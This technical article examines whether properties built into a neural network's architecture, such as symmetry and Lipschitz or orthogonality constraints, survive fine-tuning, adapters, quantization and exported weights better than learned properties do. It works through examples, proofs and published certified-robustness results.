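# Do properties built into a neural network's architecture survive fine-tuning and weight changes better than learned ones?

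## Built-in and learned properties, and the ways a trained model is changed

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. What it computes depends on its computational graph and its weights. The graph specifies the operations and their order, such as multiplying by a matrix, replacing negative numbers with zero, and adding the results. The weights are the numbers inside those matrices, and a large language model has billions of them. People write the graph, and training finds the weights.

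Some properties of a network follow from its architecture alone and hold whatever the weights are, while others hold only because training found suitable weights. The difference matters when somebody changes the weights, which happens often. Most people who want a specialised model start from one that somebody else has trained, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

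Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient shows how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network using new data, for example by training a general model further on X-ray images.

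### "For every setting" and "at this setting"

Let θ be all of a network's trainable weights and f_θ the function the network computes with them. An architectural guarantee means that f_θ has property P for every θ. A learned property meets a weaker condition, which is that f_θ has P at θ*, the weights that training reached. This condition leaves open whether P holds at any other weights near θ*.

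The strong form has an immediate consequence for fine-tuning, and Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, draw it explicitly. Their layer models competition for a fixed pool of some resource. In its simplest version it solves

M = f + Σ x_j σ_j(f)

for f, the amount left free, where M is the total, x_j is the abundance of consumer j, and σ_j(f) is how much each unit of that consumer takes up when f is free. If some x_k goes up, the right-hand side goes up, so f has to come down until the two sides agree again. The argument needs the functions σ_j to be nonnegative and increasing, and nothing more about them. So if the code produces functions of that kind at every θ, a more abundant competitor never raises the free amount at any θ, and no optimizer, loss or dataset can lead training to weights where it does. Checking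 a network after training certifies one parameter setting at a time. (Khodagholi and colleagues themselves keep the word "architectural" for designs that restrict which functions a network can express. By the quantifier, which is what counts under fine-tuning, theirs is an architectural guarantee too.)

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, proves a guarantee of the same form for a network that draws loops on a surface from a sequence of instructions. For every value of the parameters, the output for two joined sequences is their separate outputs joined, because the code appends one list to the other without using any weights. An architecture can also rule out a property for all weights. Sargsyan proves that no setting of the weights lets softmax attention, the mixing step in the transformer networks behind today's language models, both satisfy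 this joining rule and give equivalent outputs for equivalent instruction sequences.

A claim that a property holds for every θ can be tested by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and checking whether the property remains. *Proximity-Preserving Neural Subdivision* (2026) reports that a network that refines three-dimensional surface meshes kept its structural properties with random weights, including stability when the refinement is repeated. Its equivariance error (a term explained below) was about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero up to rounding. An unconstrained network fitted the data best in a single step but failed when the refinement was repeated. A test like this can refute a supposed guarantee, but establishing one takes a proof, because no number of random draws covers every θ.

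### A worked example

A function is even if f(x) = f(−x) for every x. Model A computes w|x|. Model B computes a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0), with separate weights for positive and negative inputs. If training sets w = a = b = 1, both models compute |x|, and no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

We now fine-tune each model with one gradient step on a single example, x = 2 with target 4, using the squared loss (f(x) − 4)² and a learning rate of 0.05. Both models output 2, so the error is −2. For model A, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2 · (−2) · 2 = −8, so w moves to 1 + 0.05 · 8 = 1.4. For model B, the derivative with respect to a is also −8, so a moves to 1.4. But the derivative with respect to b is zero, because max(−2, 0) = 0, so b does not change.

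| | Weights | f(2) | f(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before | w = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model A after | w = 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Model B before | a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B after | a = 1.4, b = 1 | 2.8 | 2 |

The new data was compatible with evenness, since an even function can equal 4 at x = 2. Even with no adversary involved, Model B lost the property because the data contained no negative inputs, so nothing changed b to match a.

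We can fix this by adding the mirrored example, x = −2 with target 4, and summing the two losses. The same step then moves both a and b to 1.4. This is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data so that the model learns the symmetry. It works here only as long as whoever fine-tunes the model keeps adding the mirrored examples.

### Symmetry and sensitivity

Evenness is a simple case of invariance, which means that certain transformations of the input leave the output unchanged. Equivariance is more general and means that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same (invariance) but rotates the forces on its atoms with it (equivariance). In the notation of *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025), equivariance means that f(gx) = gf(x) for every transformation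 g under consideration, and invariance is the case f(gx) = f(x).

One network can have one symmetry built in and another learned. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small plain transformers to classify clouds of points in space. Without position labels on the points, such a transformer is permutation equivariant by construction, meaning that reordering the points reorders its internal outputs in the same way, whatever its weights. Its behavior under rotation depends on the learned weights. The attention score between points x_i and x_j has the form x_iᵀBx_j, where B is a product of two weight matrices. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the dot product of the two points, which rotation does not change. For a general B, the score also depends on the points' orientation.

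As with a = b, training can produce this relation among weights, but the graph does not enforce it. The relation need not be exact, since attention depends only on differences between scores. After training on 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns on new shapes stayed nearly the same under rotation. The symmetry is expected to be approximate because the number of copies is finite. Developers also use learned symmetry in serious systems. The protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 had equivariance in its architecture, while AlphaFold 3 uses augmentation instead.

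A result by Duan and Montúfar helps explain that choice. They prove that, for linear networks trained on squared error, full augmentation and a hard-wired symmetry lead to optimization problems with the same critical points, and so to the same best solution. Both methods can therefore produce the same function, as they did in models A and B, but they differ in how the weights can change afterward. Duan and Montúfar also cite 2023 experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly as the input data drifted, while invariance produced by a penalty term in the loss lasted much better. Those experiments changed the inputs rather than the weights, but they suggest that learned properties may not all be equally fragile.

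Built-in symmetry can also be more or less strict. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) describes layers in which the designer chooses a cut-off that trades flexibility against equivariance error. These layers add no trainable parameters.

The other family of properties concerns sensitivity. A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has such a bound. After ordinary training, though, nobody knows its value, and the estimate that takes little compute is usually far too large to be useful. A designer can instead build in a known L that holds for every weight setting. The learned counterpart is adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging small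 input changes that a search can find. This often makes the network harder to fool but gives no guarantee, and developers can only test the result against attacks they know.

Model A has both kinds of property. Its evenness is architectural, but its Lipschitz bound of 1 was learned. The smallest Lipschitz bound is |w|, which fine-tuning raised from 1 to 1.4. The bound of 1 can be built in if the code computes w = tanh(v) and training changes v instead of w. Because tanh takes values strictly between −1 and 1, the bound then holds for every v. A fixed map like this, from freely trainable numbers to weights that always satisfy a constraint, is called a parameterization. The guarantee covers only changes to v, so if someone saves the resulting w and trains it directly, |w| can exceed 1 again.

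### How people change a trained model

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the site's records from February 2026 to trace which models derive from which. They found 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merged models, compared with 61,386 base models. The true numbers of derived models are probably higher, because uploaders don't have to declare a parent model.

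A model can also be changed many times in succession. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, to 146 derivatives over five generations. A learned property of the original has to survive every round of changes to reach the last generation. People often run a changed copy of the model its developer trained. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a growing layer of organisations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models.

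The main kinds of change are these:

- Full fine-tuning continues gradient training on new data, with every weight free to move.
- Adapters leave the original weights frozen and add small trainable modules. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix.
- A new output layer replaces the last step of the network while everything before it stays frozen. If the frozen part gives the same internal result for an input and its transformed copy, so does any output layer on top, and even a learned invariance comes through intact.
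- Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, for instance by averaging them, with no further training.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time.
- Direct editing writes new values into the weights without gradient descent. Another model can now do this. In results by Takehi and colleagues that *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model from 7.9% to 48.1% on a mathematics test by editing 0.016% of its weights. It also wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout in a single reply, according to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).
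- A changed graph alters the program itself, by adding, removing or replacing operations. This can leave every output as it was: the Net2Net method, as *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes it, transfers a trained function to a wider or deeper network.

An architectural guarantee holds for any weight values, whether gradient descent found them or another model set them, as long as they go through the same graph and parameterization. Adapters need care because the product they add to a weight matrix may take it out of the form the guarantee depends on. The guarantee does not cover a changed graph. For example, rewriting model A as model B with a = b = w leaves every output unchanged at first, but the next gradient step can break the symmetry.

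### Survival, usefulness and removal

People mean different things when they ask whether a property "holds up." One meaning is survival, or whether the property is still true of the model after a change. An architectural guarantee survives any change confined to the trainable parameters because it holds for all values of those parameters. Whether a learned property survives has to be measured after each change.

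They may mean that the property stays useful, but a property can still hold when it is no longer useful. If w = 0, model A is still even, but it outputs zero for every input. Or the new task might have target 4 at x = 2 and target 1 at x = −2. Model B fits both exactly with a = 2 and b = 0.5. Model A must give the same output for both inputs, and its best output under squared loss is 2.5, which is off by 1.5 each time. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) shows that learning the wrong invariance can also harm performance on a new task. Lipschitz bounds can hold without being useful too. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers that are certifiable but not robust, because the proof of stability is valid but covers only input changes too small to matter.

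Or they may mean removal, which depends on what a person has access to. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers cannot rewrite its graph. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them in any code they like, and the developer cannot take the weights back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can trivially disable the filters that developers put around language models to screen requests and answers. Architectural properties can be removed too. Model A's evenness withstands any amount of fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can remove it by deleting the absolute-value operation from one line of code.

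## Proofs about Lipschitz and orthogonal layers under fine-tuning

A classifier's Lipschitz bound and its margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, let us calculate how far an input must change before the classifier could change its answer. Fine-tuning can weaken this guarantee by raising the bound or shrinking the margin. The proofs below concern only the bound.

### From layer bounds to a certified radius

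Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of a network's layers gives a bound L for the whole network. If one layer stretches the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at most 2, and the next by at most 3, then two inputs that start a distance d apart end at most 6d apart. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a constant, the smallest Lipschitz bound is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases a distance, so that step contributes a factor of 1.

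Now suppose the network predicts class y with margin M, and somebody changes the input by δ. The list of class scores moves by some vector v whose length is at most L‖δ‖. A rival class j gains v_j − v_y on the predicted class. For a given length of v, this gain is largest when the whole movement goes into raising j and lowering y by equal amounts, and it then equals √2 times the length of v. So the gap closes by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while that is less than M. The certified radius is therefore

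r = M / (L√2)

when we measure changes by Euclidean distance. Computing it takes one run of the network.

With L = 1, a margin of 1.0 gives a radius of 0.71 and a margin of 0.2 gives 0.14. The smaller radius is almost exactly 36/255, the size at which most work on Lipschitz networks for images reports results. The radius is a distance over all the pixel values of an image together, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over them moves each value by about two thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps.

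The certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24.

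Dividing an ordinary network's scores by L after training doesn't help either, because it makes the bound 1 but divides the margin by the same number, so the radius doesn't change. As Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiplying layer bounds usually gives far too large an L because each factor describes the direction its layer stretches most, and these directions rarely line up from layer to layer. Their ordinary convolutional network classified 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a certified robust accuracy of 0% at 36/255. Orthogonal layers avoid much of this overestimate because they preserve length in every direction.

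A designer can impose a Lipschitz or orthogonality constraint through the loss, the parameterization or the optimizer. All three can produce nearly the same weight matrices, but their differences appear when someone else fine-tunes the model with ordinary code.

### A constraint in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

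(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, which for a square matrix means that W is orthogonal. The number β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task.

The gradient of the task loss generally doesn't preserve orthogonality, so it moves the weights away from orthogonal matrices while the penalty moves them back. The weights end up close to orthogonal but usually not exactly so. Even the original developer therefore has only an approximate constraint, and must measure the spectral norms of the trained layers to get a Lipschitz bound.

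The bound is less secure when someone other than the developer fine-tunes the model, because the penalty that kept it small is in the developer's training script, not in the graph or the weights. If that person trains with a task loss alone, the penalty no longer limits how far the weights can drift. The small bound was therefore a learned property, like the evenness of Model B.

We can still certify a model after fine-tuning, because the product of the new weights' spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz bound L. But nothing keeps L small. If the spectral norm of each of 20 layers grows from 1 to 1.3, L grows from 1 to about 190.

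### A constraint in the parameterization

The earlier example w = tanh(v) kept a single weight below 1 in size whatever training did to v. The Cayley transform does the same job for a whole matrix, and Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, built image classifiers with it. Start from any square matrix B of free numbers and compute

A = B − Bᵀ

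Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The layer multiplies its input by Q, and training changes B. Swapping the rows and columns of A only reverses its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. The eigenvalues of a matrix like this are imaginary or zero, which means that I + A never has the eigenvalue 0 and always has an inverse. Using Aᵀ = −A again, we get

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

because I + A and I − A can trade places, after which everything cancels. So Q is orthogonal and the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. None of these steps used the values in B, so the result holds after any update to B, with any data, loss, learning rate or optimizer.

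As a two-dimensional example, let B be zero except for t in its top right corner. Then Q has the rows (1 − t², −2t) and (2t, 1 − t²), all divided by 1 + t². At t = 0.5 the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If fine-tuning moves t to 1, they become (0, −1) and (1, 0), a quarter turn. Q is a rotation for every value of t, so it always preserves length.

The Cayley transform never produces an orthogonal matrix with the eigenvalue −1, such as a half turn. This limits which matrices fine-tuning can reach, but it doesn't affect the bound. Most image networks also use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image. Trockman and Kolter use a Fourier transform to split each convolution into many small matrices, then apply the Cayley transform to each matrix.

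Other maps work on the same principle. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. Prach and Lampert's AOL ("almost-orthogonal Lipschitz") layers take any matrix P and divide its column i by √s_i, where s_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. For any vector w, the squared length of Pw is at most the sum of the terms s_i·w_i², by the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For an input v, the rescaling sets w_i = v_i/√s_i, so that sum equals the squared length of v. The layer therefore never lengthens a vector, whatever P is. (If s_i is zero, column i is also zero and contributes nothing.) AOL doesn't force the matrices to be orthogonal, but training tends to make them nearly so, because the rescaling shrinks the outputs of other matrices more.

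All of this assumes that the code computes the map accurately. A popular alternative divides a matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, usually computed by an iterative method that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too small and the layer's norm ends up slightly above 1. Brau and colleagues warn that the certified radius is then too large. Rounding raises related problems.

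### A constraint in the optimizer

A network can also store plain orthogonal matrices and rely on the optimizer to keep them orthogonal. The set of orthogonal matrices is curved, so an ordinary gradient step, which follows a straight line, generally leaves it. For example, from a point on a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.05 along the tangent ends at a distance of 1.00125 from the centre. A manifold optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points off the set, then moves along the set.

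The largest certified networks so far come from this approach. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each orthogonal matrix X by multiplying it by exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ. Because exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so they use only the first few terms of its series when Δ is small. The errors add up, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Without that correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

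Hu and colleagues call this "constraint-free" learning, and nothing in the graph constrains the matrices. If someone else fine-tunes them with a standard optimizer, the first step generally makes them non-orthogonal, and no later step restores orthogonality. The proof that L = 1 therefore covers only the developer's training run.

The choice of optimizer can matter even without curved sets. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, equal to the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, where λ sets its strength. Growth and decay balance when a weight matrix has norm w with

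w = w(1 − λη) + η

which gives w = 1/λ. A matrix that starts below this norm never exceeds it. With AdamW, another standard optimizer, the size of the updates is not under control in this way, and Newhouse and colleagues offer no guarantee for it. So even the choice of λ and of the optimizer is part of the proof, and a stranger makes both choices afresh.

### Cached weights

A parameterization offers the best protection, but developers often remove it before sharing the model. B no longer changes after training, so recomputing Q from it on every run wastes time. Developers can instead compute Q once and store it as a plain matrix, which Brau and colleagues list among the method's advantages. AOL's scaling factors can be folded into the weights just as easily.

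Standard software can do this with a single command. In PyTorch, a layer normally recomputes its weight from the free parameters each time the program accesses it, as PyTorch's *Parametrizations Tutorial* shows. The command *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.remove_parametrizations* removes the map and, by default, keeps its current output as an ordinary weight. The library deel-lip, which provides Lipschitz layers, has a similar function called condense(). According to deel-lip's *deel.lip.layers module*, some layers store a matrix that differs from the one they use for predictions, and condense() overwrites the stored matrix with the one in use. Another function, in deel-lip's *deel.lip.model module*, exports an identical model built from ordinary layers.

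The outputs are "identical", but as with w = tanh(v), the guarantee covered only the old trainable parameters. In the two-dimensional example, the original layer had one number that mattered, t, while the exported layer has four free numbers: 0.6, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If one step of fine-tuning raises the first to 0.7 and leaves the others unchanged, the spectral norm rises from 1 to 1.08.

A recipient can restore the bound, for example by freezing the exported matrix W and training a Cayley matrix Q in front of it, so that the layer multiplies by QW. Initializing B = 0 makes Q the identity, so the model starts out unchanged, and QW always has the same norm as W. This also works for matrices from AOL and LipNeXt. But the recipient has to know that the original had a constraint and want to keep it, and a file of plain matrices contains no sign of the constraint or any reason to keep it.

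### Adapters and new output layers

For a Lipschitz bound, adding a low-rank adapter is no safer than changing the weight matrix W itself, even though the adapter leaves W frozen. If W has norm 1 and the adapter has norm 0.05, the norm of their sum can be as high as 1.05. A network with 20 orthogonal layers, each with such an adapter, then has a bound of 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65. For an input whose margin stays at 1.0, the certified radius falls from 0.71 to 0.27.

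Those figures assume that the adapters stay small, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. If each adapter has a norm of 0.1, the bound rises to 6.7 and the radius falls to 0.11. The bound also grows with repeated fine-tuning, when each person merges an adapter into the weights and passes the model on. After five rounds with adapters of norm 0.05, each layer's norm could be as high as 1.25 and the network's bound would be 87. The true Lipschitz constant may be much lower, since a low-rank adapter stretches only a few directions and these may not line up between layers, but a certificate has to rely on a bound that has been proved.

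Q is guaranteed to stay orthogonal if the adapter is added to the free matrix B, before the Cayley transform, because the transform gives an orthogonal Q for any B. Adding the adapter directly to Q removes that guarantee.

Another remedy is to limit the adapter itself. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, build adapters whose spectral norm cannot exceed a chosen number δ, whatever values training gives the free parameters. In the simplest version, the adapter is 2δ·BᵀA, where A and B are wide matrices that a Cayley transform produces together so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Under this constraint, A contributes a factor cos φ and B a factor sin φ in each direction, for some angle φ. Their product is at most 1/2, so after scaling by 2δ the adapter's norm is at most δ.

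Wang and colleagues also prove that the map reaches every adapter of the chosen rank with norm up to δ, so among adapters of that rank it excludes only those with a larger norm. They contrast this with DeLoRA, an earlier method that limits a different norm. DeLoRA has no limit if its scale factor is trainable. Freezing the scale factor makes it possible to guarantee the same limit, but DeLoRA then covers a smaller set of adapters.

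With δ = 0.02, the 20-layer network has a bound of at most 1.02²⁰ = 1.49, and the input with margin 1.0 keeps a radius of at least 0.48 if its margin holds. Wang and colleagues were aiming for steadier training and less forgetting of the original task, rather than certificates. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, on mathematics and programming, ordinary LoRA did badly at low learning rates and became unstable at high ones, while the bounded adapters did well across most of the range. That suggests the limit need not hurt performance much, though their limits were far looser than a certificate would need. A bounded adapter also can't make up for an unbounded base model. In *CRMA*, for example, Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026) keep one matrix inside their adapter at norm 1 but acknowledge that the rest of the model is unconstrained.

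A new task often has new classes and so needs a new output layer. Any new output layer preserves a frozen network's invariance, but it can raise the Lipschitz bound L. For example, an output layer of spectral norm 4 raises the bound of a frozen network from L = 1 to L = 4, and a margin of 1.0 then certifies a radius of only 0.18. The new layer therefore needs its own constraint. Prach and Lampert's classifiers use an AOL layer at the end too, and read the class scores from its first few outputs. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses a normalized output layer instead. If each class has a weight vector of length 1, two of these vectors differ by at most 2, so the radius is at least half the margin.

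### When the bound holds and the margins shrink

If a Cayley network is fine-tuned with the map in place and a constrained output layer, L stays at 1. But if the margin on an image falls from 1.0 to 0.2, its certified radius still falls from 0.71 to 0.14.

Prach and Lampert show how much depends on the loss. They trained the same AOL network several times on CIFAR-10, changing only the loss's target margin and, in proportion, a related smoothing setting. Every version has L ≤ 1.

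| Margin the loss asked for | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.35 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.41 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 5.66 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |

The version with the best ordinary accuracy has almost no certified accuracy at the larger radii. Someone who fine-tunes for ordinary accuracy and judges the result only by that would choose this version.

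So certified robust accuracy is partly a learned property even when the bound is architectural. The loss that rewards large margins is in the training script, like the Parseval penalty, and someone fine-tuning the network can leave it out just as easily. If they do, L is still 1 and every certificate computed for the fine-tuned network is valid, but many may be too small to be useful. Leaving out the Parseval penalty, by contrast, makes L unknown until someone recomputes it.

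The new data can also limit the radius, whatever the loss. If two images from different classes are 0.2 apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 0.2, since otherwise the network would have to assign some image between them to both classes. Fine-grained tasks, in which the classes look alike, therefore limit certified radii more than the task the developer trained on. No proof establishes how far margins will fall in a given case, so this has to be measured experimentally.

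### Why standard attention has no bound

Everything so far applies to networks made of matrices and simple functions. Transformers also use attention, in which each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) receives a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, which rules out a bound.

A small example shows why. Let every token be a single number, let every weight matrix be 1, and take the three tokens 0, R and −R. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with all three, so it averages them equally and its output is 0. If that token changes to a small positive number h, its scores with R and −R become hR and −hR, the average shifts toward R, and the output changes by about h(1 + 2R²)/3. For R = 10 that is 67 times the change in the input, and for R = 100 it is 6,667 times. R can be as large as we like, so no single L works for all inputs. Kim and colleagues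 proved the general result in 2021.

An architecture with standard attention therefore has no global Lipschitz bound for fine-tuning to preserve or destroy. To get one, designers have to change the attention. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance. This version has a bound, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Menon and colleagues note that this makes a tight bound hard to obtain in practice.

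Newhouse and colleagues kept the product but limited every factor in it by capping the weights and token vectors, scaling down the attention scores, and replacing the usual addition of each layer's output with a weighted average. This worked well at a small scale, where a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. With 145 million parameters and text from the internet, a model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

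A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but useless in practice, because any radius we calculate from it is effectively zero. The network probably behaves far better than that. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480, but this measurement covers only one batch at one setting of the weights. The training script also applies the caps after each step, so they last only as long as people keep using that script.

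Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound for any classifier, including one that uses attention. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the class predicted most often. Brau and colleagues explain that each class's share of the predictions, after a fixed rescaling, has the Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. This constant doesn't depend on the classifier, so fine-tuning can't change it. That makes it an architectural guarantee for the whole procedure, though the margins again depend on how well the classifier handles noise.

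Hu and colleagues estimate that the method takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. Because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample, it also has a chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an input it should not.

### How far certified models have scaled

Until recently, most networks with a built-in bound were small, usually with at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters and uses no attention or ordinary convolutions. To combine information from different parts of an image, it shifts some of the internal values by one position. This only rearranges them, so it preserves length exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, the only length-preserving filters that act on one channel at a time are shifts like these, possibly with a change of sign.

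These are the best results that Hu and colleagues report at the usual radius of 36/255, and one at the much larger radius of 1. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. They added artificially generated images to the training data for the two CIFAR sets.

| Test set | Parameters | Accuracy | Radius | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
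| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 36/255 | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 36/255 | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Results on CIFAR-10 have improved considerably since 2021, when Trockman and Kolter's Cayley networks reached 59.2% at the same radius. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter model certifies 41.2% of images, while BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, certified 40.7% using generated images. The gain is much larger at a radius of 1, where the earlier LiResNet certified 14.2%.

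Models closer to transformers lag behind convolutional networks, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with comparable certified radii. Menon and colleagues' network, which also replaces attention with shifts, certifies 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. In their comparison, CertViT, a 2023 method that constrains the weights of pretrained vision transformers with squared-distance attention, certifies 33.1% and 2.3%. Adding a useful bound to a model trained without one appears to be much harder than training with the bound from the start.

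Useful Lipschitz guarantees are therefore least available for the models that people fine-tune most. The largest networks that have one rely on plain orthogonal matrices, so anyone who adapts LipNeXt to a new task has to either use its special optimizer or train an orthogonal factor in front of each matrix to keep L at 1.

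## Proofs about symmetry under fine-tuning

Adding two equivariant layers or scaling one gives another equivariant layer, so these layers form a flat set, unlike orthogonal matrices, which form a curved set that an ordinary gradient step leaves. This makes symmetry simpler to build in than a Lipschitz bound. Flatness also allows proofs about networks that start out symmetric but aren't constrained to stay that way.

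### The equivariant subspace

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A. A transformation g, such as a quarter turn of an image, acts on the layer's input as a matrix P_g and on its output as a matrix Q_g. The layer is equivariant if transforming before it has the same effect as transforming after it:

A P_g = Q_g A for every g

These equations are linear in the entries of A, so their solutions form a linear subspace of the space of all matrices. To get from any matrix A to an equivariant one, average over the group of transformations:

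Ā = average over g of Q_g A P_g⁻¹

If A is already equivariant, every term in the average equals A, so Ā = A. When the transformations preserve lengths, Ā is also the equivariant matrix closest to A.

Averaging a 3×3 image filter over quarter turns replaces the four corner weights with their mean and the four edge weights with their mean, and leaves the centre unchanged. This reduces the nine free weights to three. In Model B, changing the sign of x swaps max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so averaging (a, b) with (b, a) sets both weights to (a + b)/2. The subspace is the line a = b.

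An architecture with built-in symmetry trains only coordinates on this subspace. Its layer is A = c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ + …, where the E's are fixed equivariant matrices and the c's are the trained coordinates. The layer is equivariant for any values of the c's. The whole network is equivariant if the functions between the layers also respect the transformations. For example, any function that treats all pixels alike respects quarter turns. Model A is the case with a single coordinate w and E = (1, 1).

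As with the Cayley transform, the guarantee covers only changes to the c's. If someone exports the symmetric filter as nine plain weights and fine-tunes those, the network starts on the subspace, but nothing in the graph keeps it there. Whether it stays on the subspace then depends on the training data.

### Three ways to train from the same weights

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, analyse this situation using gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They compare three flows:

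- The constrained flow changes only the coordinates of the subspace.
- The augmented flow can change every weight, and the training data contain all transformed copies of each example equally often.
- The plain flow can change every weight and uses the data as they are.

The proof uses the fact that transforming an example affects the loss in the same way as applying the reverse transformation to the weights. For example, Model B gives the same output at x = −2 with weights (a, b) as at x = 2 with weights (b, a). The augmented loss is therefore the plain loss averaged over transformed copies of the weights. On the subspace, these copies are all identical, so the augmented gradient is the group average of the plain gradient. This average has no component pointing off the subspace, so an augmented flow that starts on the subspace stays on it.

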